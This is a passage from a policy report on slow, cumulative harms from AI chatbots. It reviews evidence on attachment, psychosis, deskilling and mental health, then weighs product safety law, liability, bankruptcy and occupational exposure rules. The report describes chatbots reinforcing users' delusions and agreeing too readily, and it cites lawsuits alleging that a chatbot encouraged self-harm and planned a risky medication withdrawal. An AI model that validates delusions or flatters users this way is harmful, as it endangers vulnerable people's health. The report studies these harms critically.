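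*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of dose. The researchers altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

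In the four-week trial, people who used the warmer versions of the chatbot reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. Among people who had only a single conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to that interest a month later. This contrast is some of the best evidence that repetition matters, although people were not randomly assigned to the four-week trial or the single conversation.

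Meanwhile, users found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. By their classification, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

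That pattern is much milder than a clinical addiction. It is based on whether people's ratings rose or fell over a month, and some ratings will move in the worrying direction by chance. Much of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad about that without being dependent. The trial used brief daily sessions and a model much weaker than current ones.

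Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and was lower for the warmest version, perhaps because people found a gushing chatbot off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. Dose here means how warmly the chatbot behaved, not hours of use, but a rule that treated more warmth as always worse would still have ranked the five versions wrongly.

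The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, apparently because the politics group improved relative to people who had one conversation, while the emotional group stayed about the same. The month of emotional conversations may therefore have been more a lack of benefit than a harm.

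The warmer chatbots also lifted people's mood right after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the weeks. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* notes that chatbots built to deliver therapy exercises, such as Woebot and Wysa, may ease depression and anxiety, but it calls the overall evidence preliminary. A regulator that discouraged all regular use could take away something that helps people who cannot get a therapist.

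### Psychosis and other psychiatric harm

The more serious reports concern people who lose touch with reality. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, usually without a single turning point. If a chatbot contributes to that drift, this is the most serious form of cumulative harm. The evidence is mainly individual cases.

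*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly supported these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

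Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The lack of any earlier illness makes it more persuasive than most. But people entering a first episode of mania often sleep little and throw themselves into projects, so the heavy use could have been partly an early symptom of an episode that the chatbot then made worse.

Hospital records contain more cases. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish team's search of psychiatric patients' clinical notes, which found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Clinicians only record chatbot use if the subject comes up, so there may be many more cases. The figure also comes without the number of patients who used chatbots, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

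A review of records at another large medical centre also linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of these cases were in people having their first episode of psychosis. These people may be especially vulnerable, but they may also be younger than other patients and use chatbots more, which alone would give them a large share of the cases.

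Press reports are an even less reliable guide to how often harm occurs. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 news articles, which covered only 36 separate cases. Suicide was the most common outcome in the articles, as one would expect, since the news rarely covers people who become slightly more withdrawn. Most of the articles relied on chat logs or family accounts, and hardly any cited medical or police records.

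*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Of these, 36 dealt with dependence and only 7 with psychosis, while 32 were general discussions with no data. Problematic use tended to go with poorer mental health, but this correlation does not show which came first. *The Parallel Consultation*, another literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

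### Skills

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared 795 examinations that doctors carried out without it in the three months before its introduction with 648 carried out without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

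The drop in adenoma detection is closer to a real outcome than what most of the chatbot research measures, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection. Comparing these centres with others that adopted the software later would help separate these explanations.

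Even if the loss of skill is real, patients may be better off overall, since trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection while it is running. Patients are at risk when their doctor has come to rely on the software and then has to work without it. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that someone who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill without obviously losing any control over their life.

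Diel and colleagues found 15 articles on people handing over too much of their thinking to chatbots, and heavy reliance was associated with poorer cognitive and academic performance. But students who are already struggling have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help, so poor performance may be the cause of the reliance.

### Which came first?

That last problem, in which the supposed harm leads to the AI use, is called reverse causation. It can affect even careful studies. Suppose a participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial quarrelled with her best friend in the second week. She might talk to ChatGPT more because of the quarrel and also be lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the first day would not remove the false link between her ChatGPT use and her loneliness. Causation can also run both ways. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that in psychosis, early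 symptoms drive heavy use, which then makes the symptoms worse.

Self-selection is a related problem, in which people who choose to use AI already differ from those who don't. B.T.'s *Hver femte unge bruger AI til at håndtere følelsesmæssige problemer* (2026), a Danish news article, reports that one in five 8- to 18-year-olds had asked a chatbot about feelings or relationships. Of these, 57.7% scored above the clinical threshold for emotional problems. But unhappy children have more reason to ask for advice, and those who visit a school counsellor would probably score badly too, so the figure may reflect who turns to chatbots rather than harm from using them.

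Averages can also hide harm. Suppose a chatbot makes 5% of its users much worse, by 0.8 standard deviations, and the other 95% very slightly better, by 0.04. The average change would be almost zero, and a trial like Kirk's would find no effect. Researchers can avoid this by naming the vulnerable group in advance, for example people with a history of psychosis, and recruiting enough of them. But they have good ethical reasons not to give such people a chatbot that might make them ill, so trials provide the least evidence about the users who may be most at risk.

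### Are the harms too unproven to regulate?

Someone could object that the law should wait. The one long experiment on covert persuasion found very little effect, the best trial of attachment found no damage to mental health, and no one knows what share of users the cases of psychosis represent. A rule that limited use would certainly hurt people who benefit from AI, in order to prevent harms that may be small or have other causes.

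The usual reply is that only monitoring could supply the missing proof. Chung and colleagues say that formal safety monitoring and systematic research will be needed to find out whether the harms reported in the press reflect real clinical risks. If the law requires proof before anyone has to collect evidence, there may never be any proof. The companies also own much of the relevant data. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million conversations because Anthropic had them and chose to allow the work, which no outside researcher could have forced it to do.

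The reply is mostly right but overstated. Kirk and colleagues ran a large trial on an open model without needing any company's conversations. But a four-week study of a few thousand people will miss rare or slow harms, and monitoring is hard to replace for those. Monitoring does not automatically prove that use causes harm, though. A regulator that collected 3,800 cases like the 38 in Denmark would still not know whether those patients would have fallen ill anyway. It would also need the total number of users and a comparison group, such as users who received a new version of a model a few months later than others.

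The objection is therefore stronger against limits on use than against duties to gather evidence, which a plausible and serious risk can justify. It is also weaker against precautions that take little effort and could prevent serious harm. For example, directing suicidal users to a crisis line is easy and could save a life, so lawmakers could require it without waiting for a clinical trial. Capping everyone's hours with a chatbot would need much better evidence than anyone has now.

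The table grades the evidence that ordinary use causes each harm and that the harm builds up. "Moderate" means at least one large randomised experiment supports the conclusion. "Weak" means the evidence lacks a suitable comparison or measures something short of the harm itself.

| Possible harm | Most useful evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs and loss of autonomy | Sharma and colleagues: severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations | Measures potential, one conversation at a time | Weak |
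| Shifts in political opinion | Kalla: 1 point after eight weeks of covert argument | Dose depended on how often the topic came up | Moderate, against a large build-up |
| Emotional attachment | Kirk and colleagues: warmer chatbots increased attachment over four weeks | Short, and mostly self-reported | Moderate for attachment, weak for harmful dependence |
| Loneliness and poorer mental health | Fang and colleagues: heavier users ended up lonelier; Kirk and colleagues: warmth had no effect | Nobody randomised the amount of use | Weak and mixed |
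| Psychosis and mania | Case reports and 38 patients in Danish records | No denominator; illness may drive use | Weak, but the harm is severe |
| Loss of skill | Polish colonoscopies: detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No comparison group | Weak |

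## How does product safety law handle harm from long use?

Product safety law attaches duties to a product, so it can apply even when nobody has made a decision about the user. It consists of regulation, under which a company owes duties to an agency while its product is on sale, and liability, which lets an injured person sue for compensation afterwards. Both have dealt with slow harms such as cancers from asbestos, and both could help someone made seriously ill by a chatbot. But they generally require an injury that a doctor could diagnose, so they do little about small changes in beliefs or skills.

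### Duties to regulators

In 1988 Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency for household goods, to write guidelines on long-term hazards in art materials. A painter, for example, may take in a little toxic pigment every day for decades. The commission issued the guidelines in 1992 and extended them to household substances generally. The guidelines cover cancer, nerve damage, and harm to reproduction or a child's development.

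An assessor first asks whether studies of people or animals show that a substance can cause one of these harms, then estimates how much of it enters the body in foreseeable use. For cancer, the acceptable intake adds no more than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk. For nerve damage, the assessor starts from a dose that had no observed effect and divides it by 10 if the data come from people, or by 100 if they come from animals. If rats showed no effect at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable intake for a person would be 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day.

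Nobody could do this calculation for a chatbot yet. Researchers have not found a number of hours below which use has no effect, and Kirk and colleagues' results on warmth suggest that a higher dose may not mean more harm.

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act would be easier to adapt because it doesn't depend on a safe dose. A company must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, the company normally has ten working days to investigate, but it cannot wait for proof that the product caused an injury. Under section 37, a manufacturer must also report when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement or a win for the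 plaintiff within a set two-year period. Both rules apply to consumer products, which the act defines as articles, so they cover a talking doll but probably not a chatbot app.

The EU's rules go further on paper. The General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) has applied since December 2024. Companies may sell only safe products, and the definition of a safe product takes account of "the actual duration of use", as recorded in *Safe product*, a glossary entry from the EU's rail agency (ERA). The regulation's recitals cite the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Under the recitals, a safety assessment should also consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. Companies should first reduce risks through design,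 then use warnings for the risks that remain. A software update that substantially changes a product and affects its safety calls for a new risk assessment. Manufacturers must also report serious accidents, which under Article 20 include illnesses and chronic health effects.

The regulation's scope is its weak point because it excludes services, and a company that offers a chatbot by subscription could argue that it provides a service. The recitals mention items that are separate from a device but influence how it works. These might include an app that controls a toy, but may not include a general assistant, which mostly influences its user rather than a device.

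### Suing over a design or a missing warning

American law recognises a manufacturing defect when an item differs from its intended design, as when a bottle explodes because its glass is cracked. A chatbot that agrees too readily with everyone works as its maker built it, so a claimant would have to challenge the design or the lack of a warning. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the New York University law professor Sharkey (2024) explains that most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. A few also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. For warnings, courts ask whether the company acted reasonably in telling users about risks that are not obvious.

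Hailey's lawyer might propose an assistant that told her when she had asked about her ex-boyfriend ten times. The company could reply that nobody has tested whether this helps anxious people, and that it would irritate many other users. A warning that repeated reassurance can feed anxiety would be cheaper to add, but Hailey would have to persuade a jury that she would have heeded it.

Evidence of slow harm usually emerges after a product has gone on sale, so duties that continue after sale matter more here than they do for sudden harm, such as a ladder collapsing. The 1998 restatement of product liability law, a treatise that many courts follow but are not bound by, supports a duty to warn after sale if the seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk. Because the duty covers risks the seller should know about, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it never looked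 for them.

Sharkey also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a Supreme Court case in which manufacturers delivered equipment without asbestos and others later added asbestos parts. The court held that the original manufacturers could have a duty to warn about the resulting danger. By analogy, a company that supplies a model might have to warn about a companion app that another company builds on it. The analogy is limited because the court was applying maritime law and the equipment needed the added parts to work.

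### The EU's revised liability directive

American courts still disagree over whether software is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that the company was careless.

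The start date will complicate claims over harm that builds up slowly. Someone who began using an assistant in 2025 and falls ill in 2028 will have used versions from before and after that date, and the old directive still governs the earlier ones. A substantially modified product counts as new, but the parties may disagree about whether a given model update was substantial.

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This would help people like the users in the Ada Lovelace Institute's scenarios, who had no right to find out how the assistant had behaved. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity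 makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This makes a real difference in a country such as Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be fully convinced. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

In most countries, companies can still escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence matters a great deal for harm that builds up slowly. But if a product stays under its maker's control, as a chatbot on the company's own servers does, the relevant period continues after launch. A company that kept running a chatbot after good studies had shown a danger could not rely on what scientists knew when the chatbot was released.

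A claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The European Parliament also set an outer limit, called a long stop, of 10 years, or 25 where an injury is slow to emerge. If a chatbot version released in January 2027 caused a slow-emerging injury, a claimant could therefore sue until January 2052. Some workplace cancers take 40 years to appear, so even the 25-year limit would be too short for them.

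The directive allows compensation only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Østergaard's patient, whose delusions led to his admission to a psychiatric ward, would meet that test. Hailey might, if she could show that ChatGPT had worsened her diagnosed anxiety disorder. Loneliness or loss of confidence would not count by itself. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists gaming disorder but not dependence on chatbots.

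Product liability law does not cover other diffuse harms. A changed political opinion does not count as damage. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths has not been injured, although a patient whose cancer she missed has. Discrimination does not trigger liability either, so a woman whose care summary understated her needs would have a claim only if she became ill as a result.

The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". A company could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is only information. The claimant could answer that she is complaining about software that agrees with her whatever she says. That answer is more convincing for harm that built up over hundreds of replies than for harm from one wrong fact, so this exclusion may be easier to overcome in cases of slow harm.

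### How courts prove slow harm

Courts usually distinguish general causation (whether a product can cause this kind of harm at all) from specific causation (whether it caused the harm in the claimant). The absence of any earlier illness in Østergaard's patient helps to show specific causation but does little to show general causation, which needs studies that compare chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots.

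Such studies can also settle the second question crudely. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 heavy users develop a disorder, against 2 in 1,000 similar non-users. The chatbot then causes one in three of the users' cases, but nobody can tell which. An American claimant normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused her disorder, and a one-in-three chance is not enough. Some courts therefore look for studies in which exposure at least doubles the risk. Under that approach, a company may pay for none of the cases if its product causes a third of them, but for all of them if it causes two-thirds. Claimants can strengthen their claims with evidence about themselves, such as transcripts in which a delusion grows from one reply to the next.

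A different problem arises when a claimant knows what harmed her but not who made it. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer many years later, when few could find out which of about 200 companies had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Under this rule, called market-share liability, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award.

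Market-share liability would be a poor fit for a man who became delusional after using three companies' assistants for two years. DES pills followed the same formula, so each carried the same risk, but assistants differ in how warm they are and how readily they agree, and each changes with every update. The market leader could owe the largest share of damages even if he had used its assistant only for spreadsheets. He would also need the doctrine less than the DES daughters did, because his accounts would show which assistant wrote what. His difficulty would be dividing responsibility for one illness among several possible contributors.

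Asbestos law offers a closer model, since workers often breathed fibres from many companies' products. In California, a claimant can win against one company by showing that its product was a substantial factor in adding to his risk of cancer. A jury could similarly use transcripts to see which assistant endorsed the delusion and which tried to change the subject. Under the EU directive, companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it and must divide the cost among themselves. In both systems, though, the claimant's transcripts cannot replace the missing studies on general causation.

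### The social media and chatbot cases

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted a claim of slow harm from a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and Google liable, and the companies were to pay $6 million (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). It was the first such case in the US to reach a verdict. The judge later refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed. The verdict is encouraging for people who use several AI assistants, because the jury held two companies liable for harm to one person.

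Plaintiffs in these cases challenge the design of platforms because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) notes that a federal judge allowed claims about missing features, such as parental controls and screen-time limits, to proceed.

More than 3,000 cases are pending together in California's courts, and a federal proceeding has combined more than 3,000 others. Judges choose a few to try first, called bellwethers, so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth. Since K.G.M.'s trial, the companies have mostly settled the bellwethers. A trial over two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, was due to open in early November, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled on confidential terms. Bansal quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have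 decent defences on causation because it is hard to show that a specific feature caused a plaintiff's harm. But he thinks they do not want to risk a massive verdict. The law on causation therefore still rests on one verdict that is under appeal.

State governments have won far more. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by states that it had designed addictive platforms and exploited children's attention. It also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. States can sue under consumer protection laws without proving what made each child ill, so their suits work better for harm spread over millions of people.

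Chatbot litigation is at an earlier stage. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 following months of conversations with one of its characters. A federal judge in Florida let her design claims go ahead in 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle.

OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. In one, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In another, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October,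 one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

If the allegations are true, the epilepsy case will be easier to prove, because a lawyer can show a jury the schedule. The man with bipolar disorder has to explain a whole course of conversation, and OpenAI can argue that his illness would have developed the same way without it.

### When the harm outlasts the company

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. In early December, Character Technologies announced that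 a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval.

The total is about $52 million, before lawyers and other creditors take their share. Eight awards as large as K.G.M.'s would use up $48 million of it. State attorneys general told the court that the service had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Split among those users, the $52 million comes to roughly $2.60 each.

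A bankruptcy court sets a deadline for claims, and a buyer usually takes a company's assets free of its old debts. A user who is 15 now and develops a lasting disorder at 20 could miss the deadline and have nobody left to sue. Her best evidence would be her old chats, whose sale is in dispute. Nobody knows whether such late claims will arise, since the known suits mostly concern deaths and self-harm that came soon after heavy use. But Character.AI had been active for only four years, and the EU directive allows up to 25 years to bring a claim for a slow injury. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for the victims of insolvent companies but does not require it.

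Asbestos companies faced this problem on a much larger scale. Johns-Manville, a maker of building materials, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because it expected claims from workers who were not yet ill. It set up a trust to pay them, and in 1994 Congress wrote the arrangement into bankruptcy law. Under that law, a company puts money or shares into a trust, the court appoints someone to represent future claimants, and at least 75% of the current claimants who vote must agree. All later claims then go to the trust. The Manville trust ran short of money within about two years of opening, and in recent years it has paid about 5% of a claim's nominal value.

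Users of a failed chatbot company would have a harder time getting compensation than asbestos workers. The law on these compensation trusts covers only asbestos. A trust can also use a diagnosis of mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely occurs without asbestos, to identify whom to pay, whereas depression has many causes. And Johns-Manville was still a profitable manufacturer that could keep funding its trust, while Character.AI could not support its business from its own cash flow.

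### Does liability come too late?

Sharkey argues for combining liability with regulation, as the US does for medicines, where a federal agency reviews a drug before sale and injured patients can still sue. Regulators do not yet know enough about AI to write good rules, but doing nothing would leave people unprotected. Lawsuits can fill the gap because they bring out information about risks that regulators can later use. She gives the example of fracking, the extraction of gas by cracking rock, whose dangers were so uncertain at first that hasty rules might have blocked useful methods or entrenched bad ones.

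The opposing view is that a lawsuit begins only after someone has suffered, and when harm is slow, millions more may already have had the same exposure by then. The social media cases support part of this objection and also cast doubt on how much information lawsuits produce. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, told Bansal that Snap settled to keep thousands of internal documents from the public, though that is a critic's guess about its motives. Eric Goldman, a law professor, made the more general point that bellwether cases are meant to work as a statistical sample, and a case that settles drops out of it. However, litigation did get Meta to change its products.

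Lawsuits are an especially poor source of information about mild harm, because people who have lost little rarely sue. Sharkey herself notes that the classic harms in product liability are discrete physical injuries. A small loss of skill across a whole profession would probably never reach a court.

Her case for combining the two is still sound, and it is stronger for slow harm. No single claimant can afford the studies needed to establish general causation, but a regulator could require companies to fund them or release the data. Claimants could then rely on the results, and the prospect of damages would give companies a reason to act on them early. The EU directive already links the two by presuming that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but few such rules exist for everyday assistants. The combination also would not have set money aside for Character.AI's users.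 A legislature could require providers to carry insurance, but insurers would have to set premiums for a harm whose frequency nobody knows.

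## How does occupational health limit chronic exposure?

Occupational health rules limit chronic exposure by making employers measure it and act when it reaches set levels, usually long before a worker could prove an injury in court. Regulators could adapt parts of the rules on noise, radiation and screen work for AI. Regular testing would transfer fairly easily, since employers could test what workers can still do without AI. A cap on use would be harder to transfer because nobody has found a measure of AI use that predicts harm as well as decibels and hours of exposure predict hearing loss.

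### How the US noise rule works

Regulators first establish that an exposure can cause harm. They then decide how to measure the exposure, set a limit, set a lower level at which employers must start checking on workers, and rank protective measures. The US noise rule includes all these steps.

When OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, extended the rule, it described hearing as a "critical functional capacity" whose impairment Congress had told it to prevent (OSHA, 1981). OSHA also listed fatigue, stress and accidents among the effects of noise, but said these were harder to measure and to trace to noise than hearing loss. An AI regulator would also have to choose which harm to target. Lost skill is more like hearing loss than loneliness is, because an examiner can test for it.

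The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational noise exposure*, allows 8 hours a day at 90 decibels and halves the time for every 5 decibels above that. A worker may therefore spend 4 hours at 95 decibels, or 2 hours at 100. For a day with several noise levels, the employer adds up the fractions:

Dose (%) = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …)

C is the hours the worker spends at a given level, and T is the hours the rule allows at that level. Suppose someone works for four hours beside a 90-decibel machine and three hours beside a 95-decibel saw. The machine uses up 4/8 of the daily allowance, or 50%, and the saw uses up 3/4, or 75%. The total is 125%, which is over the limit, but an inspector who assessed each exposure separately would find both lawful. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a chatbot's replies one at a time may miss a harmful pattern.

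The result depends on how regulators weigh loudness against time. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, recommends a limit of 85 decibels over 8 hours and halves the allowed time for every 3 decibels above that. By this method, the same working day comes to about 537% of the daily limit. The legal limit of 90 decibels is partly a decision about how much hearing loss to accept. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) estimated that 40 years at that level adds 25 percentage points to a worker's risk of hearing loss, compared with 8 points at 85 decibels.

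Employers must act once noise reaches half the permitted dose, an average of 85 decibels over eight hours. At this action level, they must monitor exposure, tell workers the results, train them every year and offer free ear protection. They must also test each worker's hearing within six months, after at least 14 hours away from workplace noise, and repeat the test annually. If a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at three set pitches in either ear, the employer must tell the worker in writing within 21 days. The employer must also make sure the worker wears suitable protection, unless a physician finds that work neither caused the change nor made it worse.

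This is much easier on the worker than a lawsuit, in which someone like Hailey would have to prove what harmed her. An employer must also measure again if new equipment raises exposure enough to matter. For AI, the equivalent of new equipment might be a major model update.

Hearing fades with age, and OSHA lets employers subtract the expected age-related loss from a worker's hearing test result. NIOSH rejects this adjustment for individuals as scientifically invalid and says it would delay help for workers whose hearing has been damaged by noise. A yearly test for loss of professional skill through AI use would raise a similar dispute, since skills decline for many reasons.

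### Redesign before warnings

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks protective measures by how well they generally work. Removing the hazard ranks first, followed by substituting something safer. Engineering controls, such as a barrier around a loud machine, come third. Administrative controls, such as job rotation and rest breaks, come fourth, and personal protective equipment comes last. The higher measures work better because they require little of the worker, whereas an earplug protects only someone who wears it properly for the whole shift.

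An insurer that fears its claims handlers are losing their judgment could stop using AI for difficult claims, switch to a tool that finds the relevant documents without suggesting an answer, or set up the assistant to ask for the handler's own view first. Days without AI would be an administrative control, and so would reminders to take a break, like those China requires after two hours of chatbot use. A line under the chat box telling people to check the answers resembles an earplug, because every user has to act on it every time. But the ranking was developed for physical hazards, so the insurer would need to test whether the redesigned assistant preserves judgment.

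### Do small doses do harm?

To set a limit, regulators need to know how harm changes with dose. In a threshold model, exposure does no harm until it reaches a certain level. In a linear no-threshold model, every dose adds some risk, and doubling the dose doubles the added risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radiation, has used both. It assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose and that certain other effects appear only above a threshold.

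The choice of model matters most when many people receive a small dose. Suppose a linear model estimates that one unit of some exposure adds one in a million to a person's risk of an illness, and 50 million people receive one unit each. The model predicts 50 extra cases. If the exposure is harmless below five units, there will be none. Counting cases would not show which model is right if one person in 100 gets the illness anyway, because chance alone could move the total of about 500,000 cases by several hundred.

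Data often cannot settle the question, so regulators have to choose an assumption, which politicians may try to change. In May 2025 President Trump, who wanted to quadruple US nuclear capacity, ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the principle that companies should keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already below the legal limit. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC's draft rule of July 2026 kept the model because no replacement was ready, but dropped ALARA.

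Under the draft, the limit for workers would remain 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. They could refuse further protection if it cost too much, and the NRC gave $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. At that threshold, a company could decline to install a shield that spared 20 workers half a rem each, or 10 person-rem in total, if it cost more than $52,000.

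Neither model obviously fits chatbots. In both, a higher dose does at least as much harm as a lower one, but Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. A threshold is plausible for skills, because a doctor who still does a third of her examinations unaided may lose no skill. But nobody has shown where that threshold would lie. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found especially few studies that follow adults and professionals over time.

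ALARA would also need changing to apply to AI. Reducing stray radiation costs only money because nobody benefits from the exposure, but reducing someone's time with a good AI tutor would also reduce the benefit. A sensible version would target harmful features, such as an assistant's tendency to confirm users' suspicions, rather than hours of use.

### The Red Book and Bogen's argument

In the 1970s, US agencies often reached very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen draws on this history in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). A 1958 law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose. When regulators applied it to artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the test rats had received unrealistic amounts. Companies and campaigners both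 sued, and Congress had the National Academy of Sciences study the problem.

The result was a 1983 report known as the Red Book. It separated judging how large and how certain a harm is (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). If officials mix the two, they may adjust the science to suit a policy, or present a policy choice as though the science required it.

The Red Book divided risk assessment into four stages. For chatbots and psychosis, assessors would ask whether a chatbot can cause or worsen psychosis, how the risk changes with use, how many people use chatbots in that way, and how many cases to expect overall. The case reports are mainly evidence on the first question. There is very little evidence on the other three, so an official who proposed a daily limit now would be making a policy choice with almost no risk assessment to support it.

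Bogen argues that AI needs this tradition because its harms may also build up slowly, in people nobody can identify individually, while the methods for measuring those harms are immature. When a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer's choice of test guaranteed that result. Separating risk assessment from risk management would make companies and governments state how much risk they are willing to impose on the public. She also warns that companies will try to shape how others measure harm.

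Her argument for the separation is convincing because it helps people see what they disagree about, but the radiation dispute shows that it does not settle how much protection is worth paying for. She treated Trump's order as political interference with a scientific assumption. The NRC then kept the assumption and changed what companies must do about it, which is formally the division the Red Book recommended. Critics still objected. The Union of Concerned Scientists saw no technical basis for the change, while the NRC's chairman said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity", according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

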